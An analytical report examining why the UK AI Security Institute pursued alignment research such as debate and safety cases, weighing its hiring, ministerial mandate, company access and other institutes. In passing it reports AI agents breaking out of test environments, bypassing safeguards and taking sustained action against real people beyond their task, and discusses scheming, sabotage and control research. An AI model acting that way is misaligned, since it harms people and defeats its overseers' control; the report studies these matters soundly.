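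Conflicts of interest and shared beliefs are separate complaints. A government should be able to say whether its advisers own part of a company they may affect, and the department's silence was a poor response. The complaint about shared beliefs matters more for AISI's research agenda, and its strongest form doesn't depend on a conspiracy. AISI acknowledges that in June 2023 the department had just one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised the Secretary of State. A taskforce that had to hire quickly would naturally turn to the people who had already thought about catastrophic risks from AI. Many of them knew one another, and they were likely to agree on which dangers deserved attention.

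There is some evidence of such a network. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024) lists the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and ARC Evals among AISI's early partners. Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, led ARC Evals, which began as part of Christiano's organisation. People continued to move between a few employers. Hilton went from 80,000 Hours to AISI. Tom Reed worked at AISI and then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Buhl's former employer, before interviewing Irving for 80,000 Hours in 2026. Irving took part in discussions on the Effective Altruism Forum while at DeepMind, but that does not make him a member of the movement. His Forum profile was optimistic about AGI: "AGI will probably be wonderful; let's make that even more probable."

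The list of partners also includes the British AI company Faculty, the security firm Trail of Bits and RAND, which has long advised governments on defence. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of fears that AI will cause extinction, was supportive too. Hogarth quotes him as hoping that AISI would bring "hard data" to a field full of speculation. LeCun was welcoming measurement, however, and might have been less supportive of theorems about superhuman debaters.

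Michelle Donelan, then the Technology Secretary, defended the focus on frontier AI by saying that nobody had done in-depth work solely on it. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* replied that well-funded organisations, often with connections to technology companies, were already working on catastrophic risks, and that the government was neglecting other harms. Both may have been right, since the organisations existed but governments had done little with their work. Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* defended the summit as real progress on safety. Its title also refers to people who approach AI as they would any other security problem, a group the critics tended to leave out.

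Beliefs common in this community could well explain why AISI took loss of control seriously so early. They explain its work on debate much less well, because people with the same fears favour many other approaches. In 2023, Christiano had a role in the taskforce and Barnes's organisation was a partner, so people who had invented and tested debate were involved before Irving was. Yet that October the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team to "evaluate risks at the frontier of AI". AISI's Alignment Team began to publish on debate only in May 2025, more than a year after Irving arrived.

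### Selection or influence

AISI's research topics match Irving's past work, but the match alone doesn't show whether selection or influence caused it. AISI may have wanted research on alignment and hired someone who did it (selection), or it may have hired an eminent researcher for more general reasons and then followed his lead (influence).

AISI knew Irving's research interests when it hired him. Hogarth introduced him as "best known for debate", which Hogarth described as an approach to aligning superhuman AI. He recalled a potential recruit telling him in July 2023 that the taskforce might attract some good people but probably never someone like Geoffrey Irving. Later in the same report, Hogarth wrote that AISI wanted "to look beyond evaluations" and would soon announce foundational safety research. This research had been one of the institute's three priorities since its founding in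 November 2023, a month before Irving signed.

Other details in Hogarth's report favour the view that recruits influenced the institute's research. He defined the new research as a way to develop "further tools for measuring these systems and their risks", which covers better evaluation but not methods for training an honest AI system. He advertised for a head of engineering, senior research scientists, and team leaders in cyber and safeguards analysis. His main measure of success in hiring was the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI, which had risen from 150 to 168 between November and January. That measure suggests the institute wanted talent in general, and his remark about someone like Irving was about Irving's standing in the field. Irving might have been just as welcome if he had spent his career on interpretability.

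Documents from 2023 could settle much of this. A research plan or budget request from before December that mentioned alignment theory, scalable oversight or safety cases would be strong evidence that AISI chose recruits for their research topics. The job description for research directors and the names of other candidates would also help. If everyone AISI approached had worked on supervising advanced AI, it probably wanted research on that subject, whereas a list of eminent people from many fields would suggest that it was looking for talent and would let recruits choose their topics.

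A photograph of the whiteboard list, if anyone took one, would also be useful evidence. If the list included safety cases and debate, and no earlier document did, Irving would have supplied the agenda before he accepted the job. AISI is part of a government department, so anyone can request such records under the Freedom of Information Act, although the department could withhold candidates' personal data and some policy advice.

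The papers might show that AISI deliberately hired Irving to decide what it should study. That would involve both selection by managers and influence by Irving, and it is the possibility that best fits his account of the whiteboard. Irving would then be the main reason for the work on debate, but this would not explain why ministers and officials were willing to let a research director spend public money on it.

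## The view that ministers' mandate produced the work

Ministers told AISI to do research beyond testing before Geoffrey Irving agreed to join, so his arrival cannot be the only reason for this research. They also kept funding it after changes of minister and government. It is less clear that they wanted research on alignment or safety cases in particular.

### The founding documents

The Frontier AI Taskforce had three tasks: safety research and evaluations, new uses for AI in the public sector, and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). When the taskforce became the institute in November 2023, it kept only the safety work, and the other two stayed in the department.

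At the launch, ministers talked about understanding the risks. UKAuthority's *UK government launches AI Safety Institute* quotes Rishi Sunak promising "vital research into the capabilities and risks of this fast moving technology". That promise did not necessarily cover research on how to remove the risks, but the founding paper went further.

In that paper DSIT gave AISI three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, "foundational AI safety research", and exchanging information with governments, companies and the public. The evaluations would cover loss of control, with AISI testing whether systems could deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt to human attempts to intervene. DSIT wanted foundational research because tests might not reveal everything a system could do or prove that its safeguards worked. It added that "effective governance requires capabilities other than risk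 assessment". AISI later gave a similar reason for working on safety cases.

The paper suggests several kinds of research project:

- tools for governance, such as techniques for finding bias in training data and methods for checking that a company complies with regulations
- better evaluations, including research on why testers underestimate a system and which claims a test can support
- "novel approaches to safer AI systems", where other researchers had neglected a promising direction.

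DSIT's account of AISI's mission, functions and research does not mention alignment, scalable oversight or safety cases. Its examples of novel approaches include studying how synthetic data affects a model's abilities, reducing the filter bubbles that personalised assistants create, and finding responsible ways to release open-source models. Work on these examples would not have led researchers to prove theorems about debate.

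Safety cases are closer to what DSIT described, since its suggestions include methods for checking compliance and research on which claims a test can support. DSIT also said that AISI's evaluations were not meant to designate any system as safe and that AISI would not be responsible for release decisions. AISI has kept to these limits by writing templates and sketches instead of full safety cases.

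Alignment research fits best under the general wording about neglected research, which could cover almost any topic. It fits less well with the mission DSIT gave the institute, "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Tests reduce surprise by showing what a system can do, whereas a method for training honest systems is meant to change how systems behave.

A mandate this broad can permit a research programme without determining its topics. If Irving had wanted to build a team around interpretability or learning theory, the same wording would have authorised it. But ministers had written the gap argument into the mandate, which excluded some research. DSIT told AISI to concentrate on work that universities and companies could not or did not do.

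The idea of a research function may well have come from Ian Hogarth's team at the Frontier AI Taskforce rather than from ministers. The Taskforce's second progress report, published on 30 October 2023, just before AISI's launch, had sections headed "Building the foundations for AI safety research" and "A home for AI Safety research". Michelle Donelan still made a real decision in approving the function, since she could have limited AISI to testing.

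### What the renaming changed

When AISI was renamed in February 2025, Peter Kyle excluded some topics by name, which shows how closely ministers were directing its research. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the same press release that AISI's work "won't change", but the founding paper had included evaluations of biased outputs and systemic discrimination, so the written mandate did change. Security was not a new subject, because the founding paper had already put both safety and security within AISI's scope.

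The new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, including on ways to stop abusers using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. AISI would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The examples of serious risks were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, which all involve people using AI to do harm. Alignment research concerns systems that cause harm without anyone intending it, so readers might have expected AISI to do less of it.

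*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* left room for alignment research. Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and said AISI's scientists should not decide what counts as bias. But he also said the scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control".

AISI then expanded its work on alignment as well as on crime and national security, and its Alignment Team published a research agenda that May. If Kyle had been choosing the research topics, AISI would probably have moved people from alignment to crime and national security. He seems to have directed AISI's work on the subjects that mattered to him politically and left the rest to its researchers. He could also have approved the alignment plans before the renaming, in which case a spending request from that winter would probably mention them.

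In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), one speaker complained that the government had "inexplicably" renamed AISI and muddled two distinct concepts, safety and security. But the overlap between them may have protected alignment research, because an AI system that secretly works against its operators is both a safety problem and a security problem, so AISI could study it under either name.

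### What ministers paid for

A budget is better evidence of ministers' priorities than a name, but AISI's annual total does not show how much ministers wanted to spend on alignment, because it covers work ranging from anthrax tests to complexity theory.

Grants for outside researchers are more informative. Sunak's government announced a research programme worth £8.5 million at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Chris Summerfield of AISI said in the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* that infrastructure and systems would have to adapt to a world with AI in everything people do. The programme aimed to prepare society for AI rather than to make AI systems honest.

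The Alignment Project, which followed in July 2025, is the clearest case of ministers funding alignment by name. By then the Alignment Team had published its plans, so ministers were paying to expand a programme that AISI had already started.

In Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a member of the House of Lords quoted Labour's manifesto commitment to "binding regulation" of the companies that develop the most powerful models. Eighteen months after the election, he said, the government had published neither a consultation nor a draft law. Alignment research had grown in the meantime. Ministers may have found it easier to approve because it required no legislation and imposed nothing on the companies, but that is an inference from the order of events.

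The sums grew much larger in late 2026, and their purposes broadened. The Treasury promised £120 million in October. In November, 10 Downing Street announced that the Budget had put £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This came on top of £200 million from the previous Spending Review. The announcement does not specify AISI's share of the £500 million or whether it includes October's £120 million. Most of the listed purposes concern defence against attacks, and the announcement earmarks none of the money for alignment.

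### Trust and adoption

Ministers have mostly given an economic reason for spending public money on alignment. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, it described a lack of trust as one of the largest barriers to AI adoption and said that solving alignment would remove that barrier. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, repeated the argument in February 2026, saying that alignment research "tackles this head-on". In the same announcement, the government linked the research to shorter medical scans and new jobs.

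DSIT made this argument in 2023, before Labour took office, when it predicted that safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption" in Britain. Ministers of either party who want economic growth can use it to defend alignment research without predicting a catastrophe. This may have helped the research survive the change of government.

The argument is weak as a reason for theoretical work. A hospital considering software to read scans needs to know how often the software misses a tumour and who is liable when it does. A proof about two superhuman debaters would not help it decide. The argument is stronger for AI agents that act without close supervision, because a company has good reason to deny an agent access to its servers if the agent might ignore instructions.

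Events in 2026 made that worry more realistic. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that trust had suffered after agents broke out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. It agreed with ministers that Britain would not adopt AI widely without trust, but the main remedy it proposed was a law. Better tests, clear rules on liability and a regulator could also increase trust, so the need for trust does not explain why ministers would choose alignment research instead.

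Kyle also claimed in July 2025 that alignment had been at the heart of AISI's work "since day one". The founding paper's account of the research gives little support for this, and when Irving was deciding whether to join, almost all of AISI's technical work was evaluations. But Kyle defined alignment broadly, as making systems behave as people want them to, which could include testing safeguards.

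The UK government made the case for alignment in Kyle's press release by warning that existing methods of controlling AI would probably be insufficient for more capable systems. AISI had made a similar argument four months earlier. Ministers also relied on expert judgement about loss of control. Asked in a parliamentary question how his department defined the term, Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that many experts took the possibility seriously, and he referred to AISI's research.

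### The letter to Andy Burnham

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors sent the Prime Minister a four-page letter that focused on the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. According to The Straits Times, the directors wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months".

According to Inc. Russia (2026), the directors drew on three years of AISI's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was managing AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. The directors warned that this use of AI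 could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027.

They thought AI could become dangerous before it took over research completely. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to give the checking to other AI systems, and any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. This is the problem of scalable oversight. The Alignment Team had worked on the same danger 18 months earlier in its debate safety case sketch, which was about an AI agent that might sabotage a company's research.

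The letter also said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations". According to Head Topics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a digest of a German news report, it added that no known method could fully ensure that AI models always act as their developers intend.

The directors said they were "highly uncertain" that AI's capabilities would outpace people's ability to control them. Shortages of computing power and training data could slow progress, as could AI systems' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures also came from the developers' own assessments, which is a serious weakness because a company that wants investors or customers benefits from appearing to progress quickly. AISI also has trouble checking such claims because companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release and may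 never release some.

Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter and responded to it the next day. 10 Downing Street announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a plan for a "Manchester Compact" that the G20 countries would agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. The compact would rest on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
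- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The first guardrail describes alignment and oversight in everyday language. The third would require developers to give the experts something to check, which could be a safety case. Burnham had turned two of AISI's research subjects, neither named in the 2023 founding paper, into aims of British diplomacy.

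### Whether the mandate now follows the research

Burnham's stated reasons came partly from AISI. 10 Downing Street said his warning about self-improving AI came from conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies. AISI had also shown him new test results. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50. AISI had expected to use that test for several months. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI tools had enabled, made the subject urgent independently of AISI's research.

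Most of this evidence came from measurement. A testing body with no alignment researchers could have reported the cyber result and collected the companies' figures on automation. It would have been less able to judge whether safety techniques would work on much stronger systems, because that judgement requires people who have tried to make the full argument and found the missing steps. AISI's work on safety cases and debate probably informed that part of the letter, although the published accounts do not link it to a particular team.

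AISI's role in policy has also grown. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that AISI's report on trends in frontier AI was not meant to make policy recommendations. Less than a year later, according to Inc. Russia, AISI was drafting voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. The founding paper had said that AISI would not determine regulation, and voluntary standards stay within that limit. But Burnham intends to present AISI's proposals to other governments, which gives the institute's researchers considerable influence over what those governments discuss.

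Some people in industry want the standards to be compulsory. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, argues in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. He doubts that AI companies will volunteer it.

The official description of AISI's work has changed too. On GOV.UK, the AI Security Institute now lists developing and testing "mitigations", or ways of reducing risks. Its 2023 mission, to minimise surprise, did not mention mitigations, though its founding paper allowed some research of this kind. AISI's researchers had already written safety case templates and built an Alignment Team before ministers began promoting alignment by name, which suggests that the mandate followed the work.

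The department responsible for AISI may also have changed. The same GOV.UK page lists AISI under the Cabinet Office, while AISI's own website still lists it under DSIT. The website may be out of date, because a Cabinet Office spokesperson defended AISI's record in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* in September 2026, and the Commons committee that covers science now examines a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. A move to the Cabinet Office would bring AISI closer to the Prime Minister and make it easier for him to set its priorities directly.

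Letting an expert body shape its own mandate carries a risk. AISI advises ministers on how serious the danger is, and it receives more money and influence if they take the danger seriously. The directors' caveats and their published letter reduce this risk because outsiders can examine the argument. A review by people who do not depend on AISI for funding would reduce it further.

If the G20 adopts the compact, AISI will be able to cite an international commitment to make AI systems do what people want, which would give its future alignment work a much more explicit mandate than it had in 2023. But a later commitment could not explain why AISI's researchers took up safety cases and debate in 2024 and 2025, when their mandate named neither.

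## The view that dealings with AI companies produced the work

AI companies may have drawn AISI into this research in two ways. They promised to keep their models' risks within limits, so someone outside the companies had to be able to judge whether they had. They also let AISI test models before release, and what its researchers could and could not see may have affected what they chose to study. AISI itself has come close to stating the first explanation. The second is an inference from the kind of access it had.

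### Promises that somebody had to judge

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul co-hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework that would set thresholds for severe risks and explain how it would keep its models within them. Each also promised, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the model within those thresholds. The commitments do not mention safety cases, and they leave each company to explain how far outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing its models. But governments need some way to decide whether to believe a company that says its model is within a threshold.

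Anthropic and Google DeepMind had gone further. When AISI announced its safety-case programme that August, it noted that Anthropic's sketch of its rules for a future, more capable class of models included "affirmative cases". One of Google DeepMind's levels of protection for released models was a "safety case with red team validation". AISI welcomed both and had already started working on safety case sketches with two frontier AI companies, which it did not name.

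AISI also gave a reason for using safety cases that comes from dealing with several companies at once. Developers take different approaches to safety and the field moves quickly, so AISI suggested that each developer write an argument suited to its own system. AISI can't make every company follow the same rules, as a regulator could. Safety cases suit AISI because they let companies argue in their own way and still give outsiders something to check.

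The demand came partly from the British side, though. Britain co-hosted the summit, and Irving had helped with the technical wording of the commitments, so AISI had influenced the promises it would later need to judge. The Safety Case Team started soon after he arrived that April, so it could also have begun work before any company signed.

Companies have since produced arguments of this kind. Google DeepMind published the safety case on scheming that outside reviewers later criticised, and in September 2025 it extended its safety case reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models. The next month, Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed a very low risk of sabotage, and METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed it. In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training continues. These events came too late to explain why AISI took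 up the subject, but they suggest that it was right to expect demand for such arguments. METR's review also shows that people outside government can judge them.

Someone who judges safety cases has to know what a good one looks like and where it is likely to fail. That is a good reason to write templates and to look for flaws in sketches of safety cases before companies rely on them. It is a much weaker reason to invent a training method such as prover-estimator debate, since no company was about to submit a safety case based on it. In August 2024, AISI listed debate among several methods that might not work for superhuman systems, and noted that most frontier developers were not using safety approaches based on asymptotic or formal proofs.

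AISI could reply that it was preparing for arguments that companies might make years later. In 2024 it did prepare for several, working with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, on evaluations that use interpretability, and with Redwood Research on control. Demand from companies would explain this broad early programme better than it would explain the later decision to build an alignment team around debate.

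### What the testers could see

AISI traces its early access to a testing agreement at the Bletchley summit in 2023. The arrangement has remained voluntary, as Narayan told Parliament in October 2025. AISI says it has tested the most advanced models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but the government does not always say who has cooperated. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on the models being tested.

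The American institute made its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST, the US standards agency that housed it, the institute planned to work closely with AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

AISI's researchers have more access to AI companies' systems than ordinary customers do. They have tested models with the usual safeguards switched off, which is necessary to find out what an attacker could do after getting round them. AISI's specialists in attacking AI systems also work with developers to strengthen safeguards. In September 2025, AISI welcomed Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of this work. The companies had let government testers try early versions of their safeguards and versions of their models with some protections removed, and had given them internal information about how the safeguards worked.

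The companies seem to have shown AISI a good deal about their safeguards and much less about training, which may explain why the New York Times and AISI describe AISI's access so differently. AISI has said it would like to test at several points in a model's life cycle, including during training if the model overtakes the best existing one. That would go considerably further than testing a nearly finished product.

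Google DeepMind has also agreed to do research with AISI, under what AISI describes as a memorandum of understanding that expands their existing collaboration. In its December 2025 announcement of the agreement, Google DeepMind promised to share models, data and ideas. The planned subjects included ways to monitor an AI system's written reasoning and the effects of AI on people's emotions and on the economy, but not debate.

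Google DeepMind was connected to AISI's work on debate through individual researchers. Jonah Brown-Cohen still worked there when he and Irving published the first version of prover-estimator debate in June 2025. AISI needed his time for that paper but didn't need access to a secret model.

### Which research needed access

If access had produced AISI's research on making AI safe, one would expect the research to use that access, and some of it does. Testing a company's safeguards before release requires the company's help, as does testing whether an unreleased model misbehaves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its safety report, includes results from alignment tests that AISI ran before the model's release in 2025. These tests are alignment studies, but they measure a model's behaviour and do not try to improve it.

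AISI's safety-case papers needed much less from AI companies. Goemans and colleagues could write the cyber template without any particular model, although a developer would need to test one to fill it in. The misuse-safeguards example describes an imaginary assistant, and the debate sketch an imaginary research agent. AISI's early control experiments used real models, but the researchers simulated the defences themselves, so no company had to reveal its own.

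Proving the theorems about debate required no access to companies' models, so good access cannot explain that work. Poor access might have given AISI a reason to choose mathematics, because it could ask an unreleased model questions but could not retrain the model through millions of debates to see whether it became more honest. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving acknowledges that companies have an advantage in large-scale training.

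The timing does not rule out this view. AISI was getting more models to test in 2024 and 2025, while its alignment research was growing, so it was not turning to theory because companies were cutting off its access. But alignment researchers would have needed access to the training process itself, which seems to have remained largely unavailable throughout.

Open-weight models are a bigger problem for this explanation. Anyone can download these models, examine their internals and train them further. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI also has priority access to large public computing facilities. It could have built its alignment team around experiments on models that were, at least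 by this measure, less than a year behind the best, without needing any AI company's agreement.

Such experiments would have had limits, since cyber skill is only one measure of a model, and retraining the largest open models takes engineers and computing time that AISI may have preferred to use elsewhere. Poor access can explain why AISI did not try to compete with companies on large training runs, but not why its alignment team chose proofs over smaller experiments.

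AISI's researchers would have had a reason to do theoretical work even with perfect access to companies' models, because no company in 2025 had a model as capable as the systems that the debate method is meant to supervise.

### The dispute over American models

In 2026 AISI learned that a company's consent was not always enough to secure access to its models. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled them for all users. Four days later, a government minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations to have both Mythos and Fable before release. ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reports that Washington allowed Mythos 5 back two weeks after the order, but only for a set of American organisations.

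Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. OpenAI, however, let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release that same week.

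On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A senior American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

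Officially this was only a delay. AISI tests models before release so that developers can fix the faults it finds, so a delay can be as bad as a refusal if the company releases the model in the meantime. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* interpreted the request as covering these models.

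Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that British officials played down the effect and insisted the two governments were working closely together. Narayan lobbied Washington, and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported in October that the White House had reversed its position. On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". The only model he named belongs to Google, which was not one of the two companies in the reported request.

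When reporters asked about access to American models, Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation, but added that anyone who relied on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. Better evidence of OpenAI's cooperation came at the start of December, when AISI published its tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra without their usual safeguards. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the hardest of these tests, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

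AISI faced another obstacle that autumn besides Washington. It had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of its tests took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. It tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most evaluations only at the end of September. AISI could not have run all its usual tests that month even if the companies had handed over every new model.

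The dispute came more than a year after the Alignment Team published its agenda, so it cannot have caused the work on debate, though it may affect what AISI studies next. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute can no longer take early access for granted and should do more than test models before release. They suggest research on verification technologies, and think AISI could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. They argue explicitly from poor access, but do not conclude that AISI should work on debate or complexity theory.

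### Company goodwill and company money

AISI needs AI companies' permission to do its job, so it has a reason not to annoy them. It might soften or delay a finding, or avoid a line of research that a company disliked, and outsiders would find this hard to detect. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) described AISI's researchers as working away from the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. This is fair as a description of their personal position, because they do not depend on a company for their salaries, but the institute still depends on companies for models.

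Some companies also pay for research that AISI organises. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back it. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* quotes Mia Glaese of OpenAI as saying that the company's support "complements our internal alignment work". Companies therefore expect to benefit from the results. It also suits them to have a government body that helps them with research and cannot fine them.

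Personal connections add to the worry. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for a valuation of $900 billion by May 2026, so avoiding a conflict this way cost him a large gain. Matt Clifford, by contrast, planned to remain chair of ARIA, which supports the Alignment Project, after taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from its chair, Chi Onwurah, called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. It does not allege that the company influenced any grant.

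The main reply is that AISI still publishes results that companies might prefer to keep quiet. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to the New York Times report, and it released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a government whip, told the House of Lords in February 2026 that before releasing their models, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had fixed many of the vulnerabilities AISI found. Developers that want to know where their safeguards are weak have a reason to keep cooperating with AISI.

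This reply is convincing about safeguards, because the company and the public both gain when a developer fixes a fault. It is less convincing if AISI finds that a model should not be released at all, because the company's interests may then differ from the public's, and AISI would be risking its access to the next model.

The timing and amounts of funding both suggest that company money did not produce the work. Companies began paying into the Alignment Project in July 2025, after the Alignment Team had published its agenda, so their money did not start the research on debate. The fund also pays outside researchers, and it is worth less than half of AISI's annual government funding. Debate is also not an obvious choice for a team that wanted to please donors, since no company is waiting to use the theorems.

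Money could still influence the choice of outside projects. A fund that relies on AI companies might prefer research that makes their products easier to sell over research on whether they should build them. No public evidence shows that this has happened. The fund's backers also include charities and several governments' research bodies, so no single company controls it. AISI could make the suspicion easier to test by publishing the terms of each donation and any role donors have in choosing projects.

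Outsiders have had trouble checking other parts of AISI's work. It keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a July request for a meeting without confirming it, then offered a date when MPs would be away. AISI has to keep some of its work secret because it knows, for example, how to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. But it could tell Parliament which companies had refused to give it a model, and when, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

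## Other institutes, and the institute before and after its chief scientist

AISI had a gap to fill, an influential recruit, a broad mandate and close dealings with companies all at once, so it is hard to tell from its own history which mattered most. It can help to look at other institutes, or at periods when one of these causes was missing or had just arrived. The American institute appointed another inventor of debate in the month that Irving started in London. AISI also existed for several months before he arrived, and it has carried on without him since the summer of 2026.

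### Paul Christiano at the American institute

Britain and the United States announced their institutes within days of each other in November 2023. The American one belonged to NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. In April 2024 Paul Christiano became its head of AI safety, one of five appointments listed in BABL AI's *New Leadership Team Announced for U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who wrote the 2018 debate paper with Dario Amodei, were now both leading safety work for governments.

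The four explanations lead to different expectations about what the Americans would do next:

- If recruits bring their research with them, Christiano's earlier work should have appeared on the American agenda.
- If AISI was filling a gap, the Americans had the same gap to fill, unless they thought that Britain's work was enough for both countries.
- If a government's instructions decide the matter, the American institute should have studied whatever American officials asked for.
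- If dealings with companies lead to such research, the Americans should have needed it too. They also tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and had to judge the same companies' promises.

The American institute's known work is mostly testing. The Department of Commerce said Christiano would design and run tests for abilities that matter to national security, and advise on reducing risks. According to AISI's blog, the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and later assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It is unclear whether Christiano also started any work on debate or safety cases, or how long he stayed.

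Even if he did no such work, that would be weak evidence against the influence of recruits, because he had already moved on from debate. After leaving OpenAI in 2021, he founded the Alignment Research Center, where he studied how to find out what a model knows. He also worked there on "heuristic arguments", which estimate a model's behaviour with less certainty than a proof. The centre also built the testing team that later became METR, so he could spend all his time in government on tests and still be continuing his own research.

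The American institute also had far fewer resources. Its budget of about $10 million a year would pay for about 50 researchers, half the number of AISI's technical staff, if they all earned AISI's highest rate of pay below its senior leadership. That would leave nothing for computing.

The American institute had so little money that it had to choose what to work on, and testing was the natural choice because its home agency, NIST, specialises in measurement. NIST dates from 1901, whereas the UK's AISI was new and had few established habits. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI was less bureaucratic than Google DeepMind when he joined, partly because the team was small.

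Christiano also had little time under the government that hired him, because Donald Trump returned to office nine months after the appointment. In June 2025, Trump's administration removed "safety" from the institute's name. An Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In Britain, a new government kept AISI and continued to fund it, but the debate safety case sketch still took 13 months from Irving's arrival.

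The American case therefore can't show whether hiring Irving was enough to produce the work on debate. It better shows how much such work depends on money and steady political support, both of which British ministers provided. This supports the mandate explanation, although a large budget permits theoretical research without requiring it.

### Canada and the other institutes

Canada's institute supports alignment research mainly by paying other people to do it. It was among the first backers of the Alignment Project. CIFAR, which manages the institute's research programme, pays for the four Canadian projects.

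AISI's agreements with other institutes mostly concern testing. In May 2026 it agreed with the Australian AI Safety Institute to work together on good practice in evaluation and share research findings. The institutes also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members discussed how to evaluate models at a meeting in Seoul that July.

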